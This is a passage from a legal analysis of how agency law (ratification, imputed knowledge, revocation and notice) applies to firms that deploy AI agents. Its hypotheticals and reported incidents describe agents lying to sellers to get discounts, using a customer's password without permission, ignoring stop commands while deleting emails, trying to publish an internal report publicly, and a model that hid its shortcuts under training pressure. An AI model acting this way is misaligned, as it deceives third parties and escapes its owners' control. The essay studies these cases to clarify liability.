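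Anthropic also analyzed real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the controlled study because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

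A click records who approved an action and when. In court, the other side will offer this record as proof that the person knew what they were approving. The person can plausibly answer that approval doesn't prove knowledge, since most testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command that was displayed to them.

Testifying "I never read those prompts" helps a manager only when the outcome depends on actual knowledge, as in a fraud claim or when the manager is approving something the AI agent has already done. Even then it is risky, because the manager has come close to admitting that they knew they lacked the facts, which is what willful ignorance requires. If the manager clicked to approve before the agent acted, a court would look mainly at what the approval reasonably conveyed. "Don't ask again" conveys broad permission, so a court could treat it as advance authority for every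 later command of the same kind.

### When an agent's knowledge counts as the principal's

Under a rule called imputation, the law also treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows, even if the principal never learned it. Section 5.03 applies the rule to facts that the agent knows or has reason to know, if they are material to the agent's duties. The American Law Institute quotes a decision in which the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, called the rule "axiomatic".

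In one of DeMott's examples, Isabella, an art collector, hires Bernard to buy land for a museum. Before the sale closes, Bernard learns of an unrecorded lien on the land (a claim that secures a debt) but doesn't tell Isabella. She still takes the land subject to the lien, just as if she had known about it.

In another example, Bernard sells one of Isabella's paintings as a Vermeer, knowing it is a forgery. Isabella believes it is genuine, but she can be liable to the buyer for fraud because Bernard knew the truth.

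Imputation applies even if the agent kept the information secret. DeMott justifies this partly by incentives. An agent may withhold bad news that the principal would prefer not to hear, and both would benefit if that silence protected the principal. Something similar happened in Google's training run, where a penalty for mentioning shortcuts made the model mention them less but didn't stop it from taking them. But the developer normally trains the model, so a firm that only uses it is less responsible for that silence than an employer who discourages bad news.

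The rule could make the firm liable for fraud in the laptop order, because its AI agent falsely called the firm a school while having information that it was a business. That result depends on treating the software as a legal agent, which Kleinberger and the Third Restatement reject. If the software is only a tool, it has no knowledge to impute to the firm. The seller might still cancel the sale over the false statement, but a fraud claim, which can bring punitive damages, would normally require that a person knew the statement was false.

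As an exception, the law does not impute to a principal the knowledge that an agent acquires through conduct entirely adverse to that principal (Loewenstein 2013, *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement*). The exception would not help the laptop firm much, because the lie saved the firm $5,500 and so was not entirely adverse to it.

Some statutes also change the rule. In Washington State's real estate brokerage law, *Imputed knowledge and notice* provides that a principal does not have knowledge of facts known only to its agent, unless they agree otherwise in writing.

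### Can imputed knowledge support ratification?

When only the agent that exceeded its authority knows the facts, its knowledge probably cannot be imputed to the principal to meet the knowledge requirement of § 4.06. Such an agent almost always knows what it did, so if its knowledge counted, almost every principal would have full knowledge immediately and the requirement would protect almost no one.

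*Siener* is consistent with this view. The attorney knew he had settled the case without permission, but the Colorado court still required proof of what his client knew. However, the attorney also stole the money, so the exception for adverse conduct could explain the result instead.

*Henderson* supports the same conclusion. A Navient director testified that Navient visited the debt collectors to check how they dialed numbers, but did not typically tell USA Funds which dialers the collectors used. The majority looked for evidence of what USA Funds itself knew, mainly in USA Funds' own audits, and did not consider whether to impute Navient's knowledge to USA Funds.

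A court could, however, impute to the firm what an employee who supervises the AI agent knows, because that knowledge is material to the employee's duties. Suppose an engineer reviews the purchasing agent's messages as part of her job and reads the lie on Monday. She doesn't tell the manager, who accepts the laptops on Friday. The court could still treat the firm as having known about the lie. *Bockhorst*, the car insurance case, supports this because the court charged State Farm with what its claims staff knew even though another division handled the payment. The case for imputing knowledge would be much weaker if the only employee who knew were a warehouse worker who happened to see the message on a colleague's screen.

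The firm could reply that ratification requires an informed choice, and that the person who chose was not informed. The Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute on which states base their law on sales of goods, has a notice rule that offers a useful compromise. Under § 1-202, information counts against an organization in a particular transaction once it reaches the person handling that transaction, or once it would have reached them if the organization had reasonable routines for passing on important information. A court that borrowed this test would probably treat the firm as knowing by Friday what the engineer had discovered. It might not do so if the manager had accepted the laptops ten minutes after the engineer read the message.

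### Log entries and alerts

An unread log entry can prove that the AI agent lied, but not that the firm knew, because an entry gives nobody knowledge until someone reads it. Records of who opened the log, and when, are more useful for proving what the firm knew.

An alert from automated monitoring software is more likely to count because it is meant to get someone's attention. If an employee whose job is to handle alerts opens one that reads "purchasing agent told a seller we are a school", the firm probably knows about the lie from then on. If the employee hasn't opened the alert, they may still have "reason to know" of the lie, which § 5.03 covers. That could be enough where the law requires only notice, but it would not by itself satisfy § 4.06, which requires actual knowledge or a choice to go ahead without it. A supervisor who knows that 200 alerts are waiting and approves the week's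 orders anyway may have made that choice.

What a person knows also depends on what the alert says. An employee learns little from a message such as "unusual activity detected", especially if most earlier alerts were false alarms. Claude Code's auto mode can produce a more specific warning. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next. A user who then approved publication could hardly deny knowing about it.

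Auto mode switches back to manual approval after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session. A court could reasonably treat that switch as a sign that the user should look more closely, at least if the software explained why the prompts had come back.

### Does better logging only create liability?

Some companies may worry that detailed logs mainly give evidence to people who sue them. Judge Bybee's dissent in *Henderson* supports that concern. He wrote that Henderson's evidence of ratification consisted of USA Funds' own audit, which in his view recorded its disapproval of the collectors' conduct. Federal law required USA Funds to audit. A company that sees its audits used this way might look less closely next time.

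The concern is reasonable, but keeping fewer records would often make things worse. A lack of monitoring can itself count against a company, as in *Henderson*. An engineer's knowledge can be imputed to the firm even if she never wrote it down. Courts can also sanction a company for deleting relevant logs when it already expects a lawsuit.

The other side often has its own records. The laptop seller has the message in which the AI agent called the firm a school, whether or not the firm kept a copy. The firm's log might be the only evidence that its manager saw an invoice with a "volume discount" and nothing about education pricing. Even with the burden of proof on the seller, a jury may be skeptical of a firm that has only the manager's word.

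Logging is most dangerous for a company that ignores the warnings it collects. If the firm's log showed that the AI agent had told the same lie to four earlier sellers, and someone responsible for the agent had read those entries, the firm would have been better off without a log when the question was what it knew. But without one, it would still have to explain why it let software negotiate on its behalf and kept no record of what the software told people.

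## How much does ratification cover, and can it be undone?

A manager who knows enough to ratify the laptop order may want the laptops at $940 each but not the $6,000 service plan or responsibility for the AI agent's lie. US law generally does not allow partial ratification. A principal that ratifies takes on the whole transaction, effective from the day the agent acted, and can seldom reverse the decision. These rules apply only where there is an agent's act to ratify, whether the agent is the software itself or an employee or vendor who used it.

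### Effect from the date of the act

Under § 4.02, ratification is retroactive. If the AI agent orders the laptops on March 1 and the manager ratifies the order on March 10, the law treats the order as authorized on March 1. In *Russ v. Telfener* (1893), the Circuit Court for the Western District of Texas said that a principal who ratifies deliberately, knowing the circumstances, cannot take the ratification back.

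Retroactivity could be unfair to third parties, so § 4.05 restricts it. A principal can't ratify after a material change in circumstances that would make it unfair to hold the third party to the deal, unless the third party agrees. For example, if the seller's warehouse burns down on March 5, the firm probably can't ratify the order on March 10 and demand damages for late delivery.

A principal also can't ratify after a deadline that fixes someone else's rights. Suppose an AI agent renews an office lease without authority on the last day allowed, and the firm approves the renewal a week later. The landlord can treat the right to renew as lapsed. In the English case *Smith v Henniker-Major and Co* (2002), Lord Justice Robert Walker wrote that ratification fails where it would unfairly prejudice a third party, including when a time limit has passed. California's Civil Code states the general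 principle that a later approval can't validate an earlier unauthorized act if this would harm outsiders who haven't agreed to it (*Ca. Civ. Code § 2313*).

### The whole deal or none of it

Under Section 4.07, a ratification is effective only if it covers the entire act, contract or other single transaction. Otherwise, as DeMott explains, the third party would have a contract on terms it never accepted.

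Suppose the manager writes to the seller, "We'll keep the laptops but not the service plan." Under § 4.07, the manager has proposed a new contract and ratified nothing. If the seller refuses, the firm has to return the laptops. California's rule sounds harsher: ratifying part of an indivisible transaction ratifies all of it. But the two rules often lead to the same result, because a firm that keeps using the laptops after the seller refuses is acting as though it accepts the order.

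Under North Carolina's model jury instruction, the UNC School of Government's *516.15 Agency Ratification*, a principal also cannot ratify only part of an agreement. To avoid being bound, the principal must reject all of it within a reasonable time of learning the facts.

An Arkansas decision, *Froug, Smulian & Co. v. Outcault Advertising Company* (1914), went further against the principal. A company knew that its agent had made a contract but did not know all the terms. It accepted some of the benefits, and the court held that it had ratified the whole contract. This is easy to justify if the company realized that it hadn't read the terms and went ahead anyway, but harder to reconcile with § 4.06 if it reasonably thought it knew them all.

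The firm's best argument for refusing the service plan is that the plan was a separate transaction. If an insurance company sold the plan under its own contract, the firm could ratify the laptop purchase and repudiate the plan. If the seller lowered the price of the laptops because the buyer was also taking the plan, the laptops and the plan are part of one transaction. An itemized invoice helps the firm a little, but sellers routinely itemize the parts of a single deal.

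### The means used to get the deal

A firm that ratifies a contract also becomes responsible for the lies its AI agent told to get it. Otherwise, the firm could keep the $940 price while disowning those lies.

In *Rakestraw v. Rodrigues* (1972), the California Supreme Court applied the rule to people who had helped with a forgery. Joyce Rakestraw's husband had signed her name to a $75,000 note and a deed securing it with her property. There was evidence that his friend Rodrigues had told a notary he saw her sign the deed. The court held that by ratifying the loan, she had ratified the entire transaction, including what Rodrigues did. It cited a legal encyclopedia's rule that ratification extends to every means the agent used "as an inducement" to the third party.

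The word "inducement" limits the rule. Ratifying this order makes the firm responsible for the lie to this seller, but not for a lie that the AI agent told another seller the day before.

### The coal and the broken window

Ratification can also make a principal liable for an accident that nobody intended or approved. Patrick Dempsey ordered coal from a dealer, James Chambers. A man named McCullock, who did not work for Chambers, delivered it on his own initiative and broke a plate-glass window. Walter recounts in *Dempsey v. Chambers* that Chambers later billed Dempsey for the coal, and that the trial court held that billing him ratified the delivery.

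In 1891, Massachusetts's highest court upheld the judgment against Chambers for the broken window. Holmes wrote for the majority in *Dempsey v. Chambers* that Chambers did not have to approve the breakage to be liable for it. By ratifying the delivery, Chambers had made McCullock his servant from the beginning, and a master is liable for a servant's negligence at work.

Holmes reached this result reluctantly. "If we were contriving a new code to-day," he wrote, "we might hesitate" to make someone a party to a tort merely because they assented to it afterwards. He also doubted whether the rule should cover a stranger who assaults someone in the street while claiming to be another man's servant, even if the other man later approves. But he thought precedent required him to hold Chambers liable. The earliest English examples he found involved people who kept property that someone else had wrongfully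 obtained.

### Does merging the code ratify the use of the password?

Suppose a company asks an AI coding agent to connect its product to a customer's database. The agent finds the customer's administrator password in an old file, uses it without permission to learn how the database works, and then writes the code. An engineer with authority to approve the work learns this from the log and adds the code to the company's product. The customer sues the company over the intrusion.

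The customer can argue that the intrusion and the code were one piece of work. The AI agent used the password to write the code, and the company kept the code knowing how the agent had produced it. *Dempsey* helps the customer, because the broken window there contributed nothing to the coal delivery, while the password contributed directly to the code. The customer could also cite Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law*, which argues that a principal entitled to the benefits of using an agent should also bear the foreseeable costs.

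The company can reply that § 4.07 prevents a principal from rewriting a bargain, but the customer had not bargained with the AI agent, and the password did not induce anyone to agree to anything. *Dempsey* does not fit well either. Chambers was liable for the window because the law treated McCullock as his servant, and a court may not treat software, or an independent vendor that runs it, the same way.

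The company could also point out that § 7.04 makes a principal liable for an agent's tortious conduct when it ratifies that conduct. The engineer may have merged the code because it passed its tests, while strongly disapproving of the intrusion. Dalley's theory doesn't fully answer this point. If the company should pay because it chose to use an agent, it should pay whether or not the engineer merged anything.

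The company has the better argument if the password only saved time, for example because the customer's public documentation contained the same information. But if the code contains data that the agent copied during the intrusion, the customer has the better argument, because the company would be keeping what the agent wrongfully took. If the merged code continues to log in with the password, the customer hardly needs ratification, because the company is now making new, unauthorized logins with a product that its own engineer approved.

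An engineer who wants the code without approving the intrusion should say so in the merge record, report the intrusion and have someone replace the password. Rewriting the affected code from permitted sources would be even stronger evidence that the engineer did not approve. These steps would not remove any liability the company already had on other grounds. If the engineer knew nothing about the password and had no warning of it, merging the code would not ratify the password's use.

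### Punitive damages

Ratification can also expose a principal to punitive damages, which a court awards to punish a wrongdoer, in addition to compensating the victim. In some states, an employer may owe them whenever an employee commits a serious enough wrong at work. Other states require some fault by the employer itself, and ratification is one way to prove it. In California, a corporation generally owes punitive damages for an employee's wrong only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in it, authorized it, ratified it or knowingly disregarded the danger.

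According to a California appeals decision that Justia quotes, keeping an employee who has committed misconduct may be evidence of ratification. California courts generally use this theory when an employer fails to investigate or respond to a complaint of an intentional tort such as assault. By analogy, a seller who complained about the lie and got no answer would have a stronger claim than one who never complained.

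Such a claim is harder to prove when an AI agent told the lie, because punitive damages usually require malice, fraud or a similar state of mind. If nobody at the firm knew about the lie at the time, the seller would have to rely on what managers did after they found out. The award could still be large compared with the discount. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. With compensation of $5,500, an award of nine times that amount would be $49,500, which is more than the laptops cost.

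### Partial ratification and withdrawal in other countries

The seller may also want to leave the deal. According to DeMott, in the US it can withdraw before ratification, apparently even if it knew from the start that the agent lacked authority. England's rule against withdrawal comes from *Bolton Partners v Lambert* (1889), in which a buyer tried to withdraw his offer after an agent had accepted it without authority. The principal later ratified the acceptance, and the buyer was bound. Lord Justice Fry objected that the rule leaves a person with neither a contract nor the freedom to withdraw. A Scottish court later took up the same rule in *Gray*, which Walker (2022) discusses, after someone without express authority dismissed an employee.

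German law (LawEuro, *German Civil Code (BGB)*, 2021) and Dutch law (according to the Dutch firm Maak Law) give the third party more ways to end the uncertainty.

| Country | Can the principal ratify only part? | When must the principal ratify? | Can the third party withdraw first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Not against the third party | Before changes that would make ratification unfair | Yes |
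| England | Not against the third party | Within a reasonable time | No |
| Germany | Perhaps, if the parties would have made the deal without the rest | Within two weeks, if the third party demands an answer | Yes, unless it knew that authority was missing |
| Netherlands | Sometimes | Within a reasonable period that the third party sets | Yes, unless it knew or should have known that authority was missing |

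The German entry on partial ratification is inferred from § 139 of the code, a general rule on partly void contracts. The Dutch rule comes from the third party's duty to limit its losses. A Dutch court might therefore require the seller to accept a sale of the laptops without the service plan, if that was a reasonable way to reduce the seller's loss.

The seller would then have to claim the rest of its loss from the agent. DeMott notes that the third party bears the risk that the agent cannot pay. German law has the same weakness. Under § 179, if the principal refuses to ratify, the third party can usually either make the agent perform the contract or claim damages from it. Both remedies are worthless against software, although they could be valuable against a vendor that acted as the agent.

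A Dutch court may also consider why the seller wants to withdraw. DeMott explains that withdrawing merely to get a better price elsewhere can be contrary to good faith. In US law, § 4.05 has no such condition, so the seller could withdraw because another buyer offered $1,000 per laptop.

### Undoing a ratification

A principal that ratified without knowing the facts may be able to avoid being bound, but the procedure varies. California Civil Code § 2314, which Guam copied as 18 GCA § 20211, lets a principal rescind a ratification only if it was made without proper consent or with "imperfect knowledge of the material facts". Under § 4.06 of the Restatement, a ratification made in innocent ignorance of the facts has no effect, so there is nothing to rescind.

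The difference matters if the manager approves the order, learns about the lie and does nothing for two months. Under either rule, a court could treat the delay as a new and informed ratification, but the California wording makes it clearer that the firm has to act. That wording also leaves unclear whether the firm can rescind if the manager knowingly took a risk. Such a manager did have imperfect knowledge, but letting the firm rescind would remove the consequences of willful ignorance. A court would probably find that the firm accepted the risk.

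A firm that has used the laptops can still repudiate the order when it learns the truth. Joyce Rakestraw argued that she had no real choice once she discovered the forgeries, because her husband's business had already spent the loan. Wright disagreed, because Rakestraw could have told the lender that the signatures were not hers, even without returning the money. Instead, she consulted a lawyer, asked for shares in the business, worked there and waited three years to object.

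UETA's remedy for typing errors isn't available to someone who has already benefited from the goods. Under § 10, which the Illinois General Assembly's *815 ILCS 333/10* reproduces, a shopper who orders 50 laptops instead of 5 from a seller's AI agent can't cancel after selling ten of them, even if the shopper hadn't yet noticed the error. This is stricter than the rule for ratification, under which the same sale usually wouldn't count as ratifying the order because the shopper didn't know about the error.

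UETA's drafters wanted to stop people from canceling deals that nobody could fully reverse. In their example, a customer who has received information can delete the file but has already had access to its contents. A business cannot remove the shopper's right to cancel through its terms of service, but it can avoid the problem by adding a confirmation screen.

### What the firm would owe

The lie saved the firm $5,500 (50 × $110), and the service plan costs $6,000. The figures below apply if the software is an agent without apparent authority, the firm has not yet paid, and the laptops and the plan are one transaction.

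| What the firm does | What it could owe |
|---|---|
| Ratifies the order, knowing about the lie | $47,000 for the laptops + $6,000 for the plan + up to $5,500 for the lie = up to $58,500 |
| Repudiates the order and returns the laptops unused | Nothing under the contract |
| Learns of the lie after a month's use, then repudiates and returns the laptops | The fair value of the use, or $1,500 if that is $30 per laptop |
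| Learns of the lie after a month's use and keeps the laptops anyway | Up to $58,500, as if it had known from the start |

The seller's loss is $5,500 only if it would otherwise have charged list price. If it normally charges businesses $1,000 per laptop on orders of fifty, the lie cost it only 50 × $60 = $3,000. The seller could instead cancel the sale, take the laptops back and refund whatever the firm had paid.

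Fifty laptops at list price cost $52,500, which is $6,000 less than the most the firm could owe if it ratifies. A firm that doesn't want the plan should therefore repudiate the order and openly offer to buy the laptops. The seller would have to agree, because repudiation gives the firm no right to keep them at any price. If the firm has already resold or destroyed them, it would probably owe their reasonable value, which may differ from the contract price of $940 each.

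### Claims against the agent and the vendor

Ratification releases the agent from liability to the principal for acting without authority, and the principal may also owe the agent a commission on the deal. But a principal that had no real choice about ratifying keeps its claim against the agent.

The leading example is *Pac. Vinegar & Pickle Works v. Smith* (Henshaw, 1907). The company's directors had authorized its president, Sidney Smith, to give a customer about $15,000 of credit. He let the debt grow to roughly $60,000, hid this from the directors and charged the customer commissions for renewing its loans. When the customer went bankrupt, the company recovered what it could in the bankruptcy and sued Smith's estate for the rest. The estate argued that the company had ratified the loans by collecting on them.

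The California Supreme Court disagreed. The company could not have canceled the sales, because Smith had appeared to the customer to have authority. Collecting the debt only reduced the loss that Smith's estate was liable for. Henshaw compared this to an agent who must sell wheat for at least a dollar a bushel but sells it for fifty cents. If the buyer can enforce the sale, the principal can take the fifty cents and sue the agent for the other fifty.

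The estate also argued that the directors should have known about the debt from the company's books. Henshaw accepted that courts treat directors as knowing what is in those books to protect third parties and stockholders, but not to protect a dishonest officer. A seller might cite this rule to argue that a firm knows what is in its AI agent's log. The comparison is weak, because supervising the accounts is part of a director's job. A vendor that acted as the firm's agent would have even less reason to rely on a log the firm hadn't read.

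A principal that does have a choice must be consistent. In the English case *Verschures Creameries* (1921), a carrier delivered a creamery's goods to a customer the creamery had told it not to supply. The creamery sued the customer for the price and won. When the customer did not pay, the creamery sued the carrier and lost, because it had already chosen to treat the delivery as a sale. Charnley's *Ratifying an agent's breach of authority* quotes Lord Justice Scrutton's explanation that a party cannot both accept and reject the same instrument.

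A software vendor is not automatically in the same position as Smith or the carrier, because a vendor that only licenses software has usually not agreed to act for the firm and under its control, as § 1.01 requires of an agent. Ratifying the laptop order would therefore not by itself release the firm's claim that the software's spending cap failed, although the contract with the vendor might restrict that claim.

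The vendor could cite *Rakestraw* in reply. Rodrigues was probably not Joyce Rakestraw's agent before she ratified the forgeries, but her ratification made him one and then released him. But Rodrigues personally took part in a transaction that someone carried out in her name, so a vendor that places orders in its customers' names looks more like him than one that supplies a program for customers to run.

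French and Belgian law let a principal ratify a contract while expressly reserving its claims against the agent. In the United States, a written reservation helps show that the firm is only limiting its loss, but it may not preserve those claims if the firm could have repudiated the order. If apparent authority commits the firm to the service plan, the firm cannot repudiate it. The firm can pay the $6,000, recover what it can by canceling or reselling the plan, and still claim the difference from a vendor that acted as its agent.

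## What follows if the principal never revokes the agent's authority?

Failing to revoke an agent's authority doesn't by itself ratify a past act, because revocation withdraws authority only for future acts. A firm can repudiate an unauthorized laptop order and leave its AI agent running, or ratify the order and switch the agent off the same day. But without revocation the agent keeps whatever authority it had, and if the principal stays silent after learning what the agent did, that silence can increase the principal's liability.

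### Keeping the agent is not approval

A principal does not ratify an agent's unauthorized acts merely by never revoking the agent's authority. The Ninth Circuit's model instruction requires a decision to approve the acts, and a principal may keep an agent for other reasons, for example because it usually does good work. Almost every principal can revoke its agent's authority at any time, so if failing to do so were ratification, keeping an agent would ratify everything it had done, including acts the principal knew nothing about. In *Henderson*, USA Funds' failure to have the debt collectors replaced counted against it only alongside other evidence, including audits that had reported problems.

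In California, keeping an employee after misconduct may be evidence of ratification, but keeping a software agent could count for or against it. A firm can switch off a program without paying severance, so its failure to do so is harder to explain. But it can also correct a program without replacing it. If an AI agent falsely calls itself a school, and the firm keeps the agent but adds a rule against saying so, the firm has shown that it disapproves of the lie.

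### When silence ratifies a past act

Under comment f to § 4.01 of the Restatement, silence can ratify an act if the principal has reason to know that others will take it as consent. In *Panamerican Operating, Inc. v. Maud Smith Estate* (2013), a Texas appeals court quoted the Restatement's general test, under which silence counts as consent if others will take it that way and a reasonable person who disagreed would have spoken up.

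DeMott explains that a principal who learns all the facts and says nothing has not yet indicated consent. Past dealings can make silence a sign of consent. If a firm has always complained within two days about orders it didn't want, the seller can infer from a month of silence that it accepts this one. Silence is also stronger evidence of consent when the principal keeps a benefit. The Chicago Daily Law Bulletin (2021) reports an Illinois appeal about a client who let his attorney negotiate a settlement. He learned the details, did not object and accepted the benefits, so he could no longer deny his attorney's authority.

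Harris (2024), in *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court*, gives delay more weight. After studying fifteen Supreme Court cases, he concludes that ratification does not depend on the principal's personal assent. A principal that knows the material facts can be responsible because it waited too long to disapprove. The two accounts could differ on a firm that knows about an order, receives nothing and stays quiet. DeMott would look for something that gave the silence meaning, while Harris would focus on how long it lasted.

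In the United States, no fixed period of silence amounts to ratification. The Washington Supreme Court (1905) found ratification where an agent had departed from instructions and the principal's months of silence had led the other side to believe the principal was satisfied. Courts infer ratification from silence more readily when an agent departs from instructions than when a stranger acts in the principal's name. That could hurt a firm that deployed an AI agent itself. But silence cannot give a program a false sense of security, so a court would have to consider whether it misled a seller or a vendor.

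### When silence enlarges future authority

By not objecting to one unauthorized act, a principal can also authorize later ones like it. Under comment e to § 2.02, as DeMott quotes it, an agent's reasonable understanding of its authority depends partly on whether the principal knew of similar acts and acquiesced in them. Suppose the AI agent pays $1,030 per laptop three times, despite the $1,000 limit, and the manager reads each report without objecting. A human agent could reasonably conclude that the firm tolerates small overruns. A fourth such purchase might then be within actual authority and need no ratification.

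Software may have no record of the manager's reaction. Under section 2.02, which H2O reproduces, the test is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would interpret the principal's wishes, given the "circumstances of which the agent has notice". If the program starts each task without information about earlier ones, the manager's tolerance is not among those circumstances. The argument for wider authority is stronger if the program stores a note that the manager accepted $1,030.

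Under comment b to § 3.03, the principal's inaction can also create apparent authority if it gives a third party reason to believe that the principal intentionally acquiesces. A seller that the firm has promptly paid for three orders above the limit may have such a reason, unlike a seller that has never dealt with the firm.

### When silence prevents a denial

Estoppel protects a third party who relied on a false appearance that the principal should have corrected, even if the principal never consented to anything. Under § 4.08 of the American Law Institute's text, estoppel can stop a principal from denying a ratification it appeared to make. Two other sections deal with appearances of agency.

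Under Section 2.05, someone who never indicated that the actor had authority can still be liable if they intentionally or carelessly caused the third party's belief that it did, or if they knew about that belief and took no reasonable steps to correct it. Suppose a former contractor's AI agent keeps ordering custom parts in a firm's name. The firm sees the confirmations, realizes that the supplier thinks the orders are genuine, and ignores them. If the supplier then makes parts that nobody else will buy, the firm may be liable. The supplier must have reasonably changed its position to its detriment, so an order it could cancel at no cost would not be enough.

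Section 2.06 covers an undisclosed principal, whose existence the third party doesn't know about. A customer could be in this position if a shopping service acts as their agent but buys in its own name. If the customer has notice that the service is exceeding its authority and that sellers might rely on its conduct, the customer must take reasonable steps to tell the sellers. The customer also can't rely on private limits that would have surprised a seller who knew whom the service was buying for. A secret $1,000 cap might therefore give the customer little protection.

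### How revocation works

Under § 3.10, a principal can revoke an agent's actual authority even after agreeing not to. The principal may owe damages for breaking the agreement, but the authority still ends. A firm that signs a one-year contract with a purchasing vendor might have to keep paying the vendor's fees, but it can withdraw the vendor's authority to buy. Revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it.

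The main exception is a power given as security, which protects the person who holds it or someone else. Suppose a borrower lets a lender sell pledged cryptocurrency if its price falls too far, and the lender uses software to make the sale. The borrower can't avoid the sale by telling the lender, or its program, to stop. Under § 3.12, the power must protect a property interest or secure a duty separate from those of an ordinary agency relationship. A vendor therefore can't make its authority irrevocable just by calling it that in its terms of service.

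Authority can also end without an instruction to stop. Under § 3.09, it ends as the parties agreed, or when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer consent. A human buyer who hears that the firm has canceled its new office should realize that the firm no longer wants fifty laptops for it.

It is harder to say what an AI agent should have realized. The cancellation notice might be in a mailbox that the program can search but has no reason to open. A court could ask what a reasonable person would have concluded from the information the program had actually processed. The court could also consider everything the program could access, but that would often let a firm escape an order because of an email its own staff had forgotten.

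### What counts as notice to an AI agent?

An incident in February 2026 shows why sending a stop command may not be enough. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had connected an OpenClaw agent to her email and told it to ask for confirmation before acting. The setup had worked for weeks in a test inbox, but in her real inbox the agent lost the instruction and began deleting messages.

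According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, this happened during context compaction, when software shortens the earlier part of a long session so the AI model has room to continue. Yue repeatedly told the agent to stop, but it didn't. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says the agent deleted hundreds of emails. Yue had to run to the computer hosting the agent.

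If OpenClaw had been a human assistant, its authority to delete emails would have ended when it received Yue's first stop message. A person who has received notice doesn't regain authority by forgetting the notice. By analogy, a court could find that an AI agent has notice once a message reaches the channel through which it normally takes instructions, even if the software later discards the text. A rule that required the program to understand the message would be harder to apply, and would leave authority in place when the software was malfunctioning most badly.

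That approach would help Yue only if the legal status of the deletions mattered to someone else. Suppose the agent had been sending offers to sellers instead. Her message could have ended its actual authority, but a seller might still have relied on its apparent authority. If the software was only a tool, it had no authority to revoke, and she would have had to argue that offers sent after the message were not her own acts. A failed stop command would support that argument, but the seller could reply that her equipment sent the offers and that sellers had no way to see the command.

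Revocation is simpler if a vendor is the legal agent, because a company can receive notice even when its software does not respond. If a customer clicks "revoke" on the vendor's website and the program then places another order, the vendor has probably acted without actual authority. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) recommends that payment providers apply a user's revocation before the next transaction. The timing matters because monitoring and enforcement may not work well on software that operates at high speed and scale, as Kolt (2026) warns.

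### Subagents and queued tasks

AI agents often divide a task among other programs, which developers call subagents. In law, a subagent is a person whom an agent appoints to do some of the principal's work. Under Section 3.15, an agent may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so, and is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. A program is not a person, so a court would probably treat a software subagent as part of the system that launched it.

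If one vendor hires another, however, the second vendor can be a legal subagent. Revocation depends on notice, so a subagent that hasn't received it can probably still act with authority. A firm that wants immediate certainty should notify both vendors. With helper programs, the problem is technical, because stopping the main program may leave a helper running with its own copy of the login credentials.

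The effect of revocation on a queued task depends on how much of the task the agent has completed. If the firm schedules an order for Friday but revokes it on Thursday, the agent no longer has actual authority to place it. Revocation does not undo a contract that the agent made on Wednesday.

An unanswered offer falls between these cases. Suppose a firm's authorized AI agent offers on Monday to buy twenty laptops, the firm revokes the agent's authority on Tuesday, and the seller accepts on Wednesday. The firm probably has a contract, because the offer was authorized when the agent made it and nobody told the seller that the firm had withdrawn it.

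### Which third parties must be told?

Ending actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority. Under § 3.11, apparent authority continues until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority.

*Sherman, Taff and Bangert, P.C. v. Clark Equipment Company* (2004), a Missouri appeal, shows how long that can take. For years, Clark Equipment's associate general counsel, David Field, had hired the lawyer Wayne Taff to defend lawsuits over the company's forklifts. In 1992 Clark moved its forklift business, along with Field, into a subsidiary, and nobody told Taff. He noticed that the letterhead now said Clark Material Handling, but Clark had long used "material handling" as the name of its forklift division, and Field's office was still in Lexington, Kentucky.

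Field later assigned Taff three more cases, and Taff's firm sued Clark Equipment for more than $96,000 in unpaid fees and interest. Judge Paul Spinden wrote that Clark was liable even if Field was no longer its agent, because Clark had not told Taff. Similarly, a seller could easily overlook a new company name at the bottom of an AI agent's emails.

The Arkansas case *Courtney v. G. A. Linaker Co* describes court decisions as practically unanimous in protecting third parties who had no notice. The principal should keep proof that it gave notice. In *Baum v. Rice-Stix Dry Goods Company* (1942), another Arkansas case, the evidence conflicted over whether a store owner had told a supplier that his manager could no longer buy goods, so a jury had to decide.

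A firm that revokes its AI agent's authority should therefore tell the sellers that have dealt with the agent and anyone still negotiating with it. The firm doesn't have to notify every seller, but it should close any account or public page, such as a customer-service chat, that makes the agent look authorized. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that a chatbot's apparent authority depends on what the business led customers to believe. An internal memo withdrawing the chatbot's power to offer discounts doesn't change what customers see.

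FBT Gibbons, a law firm, points out that a transaction can be authenticated without being authorized. A working password shows which account placed the order, but not whether the agent still had permission. Even so, if a company leaves the account open, a seller can argue that the company is still presenting the agent as its buyer.

Under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments from consumers' accounts, a consumer who gives someone a card or access code must notify the bank to withdraw that person's permission. Until then, according to *Part 1005*, the person's transfers do not count as unauthorized, even if the consumer has told the person to stop.

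Applying that rule to AI agents requires some inference, because the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* page defines a "person" as an individual or an organization. A vendor that runs the agent fits the definition. If the software is the consumer's own tool, the bank can argue that the consumer made the payment. Either way, the consumer will probably bear the loss until the bank receives notice.

Regulation E covers consumers, so it doesn't protect the laptop firm. Goodwin explains that commercial payments generally come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. If the bank and the firm agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith, a payment can bind the firm even if nobody authorized it. An AI agent that still has valid credentials might therefore commit the firm's money after the firm revokes the agent's authority.

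### The second laptop order

Suppose the firm had scheduled a second order, for 20 more laptops, to be placed a week after the first delivery. The manager reads the report on the first order, which includes the message calling the firm a school, and does nothing. The second order goes to a different seller. The AI agent tells the same lie and gets the same discount of $110 per laptop, which saves the firm $2,200.

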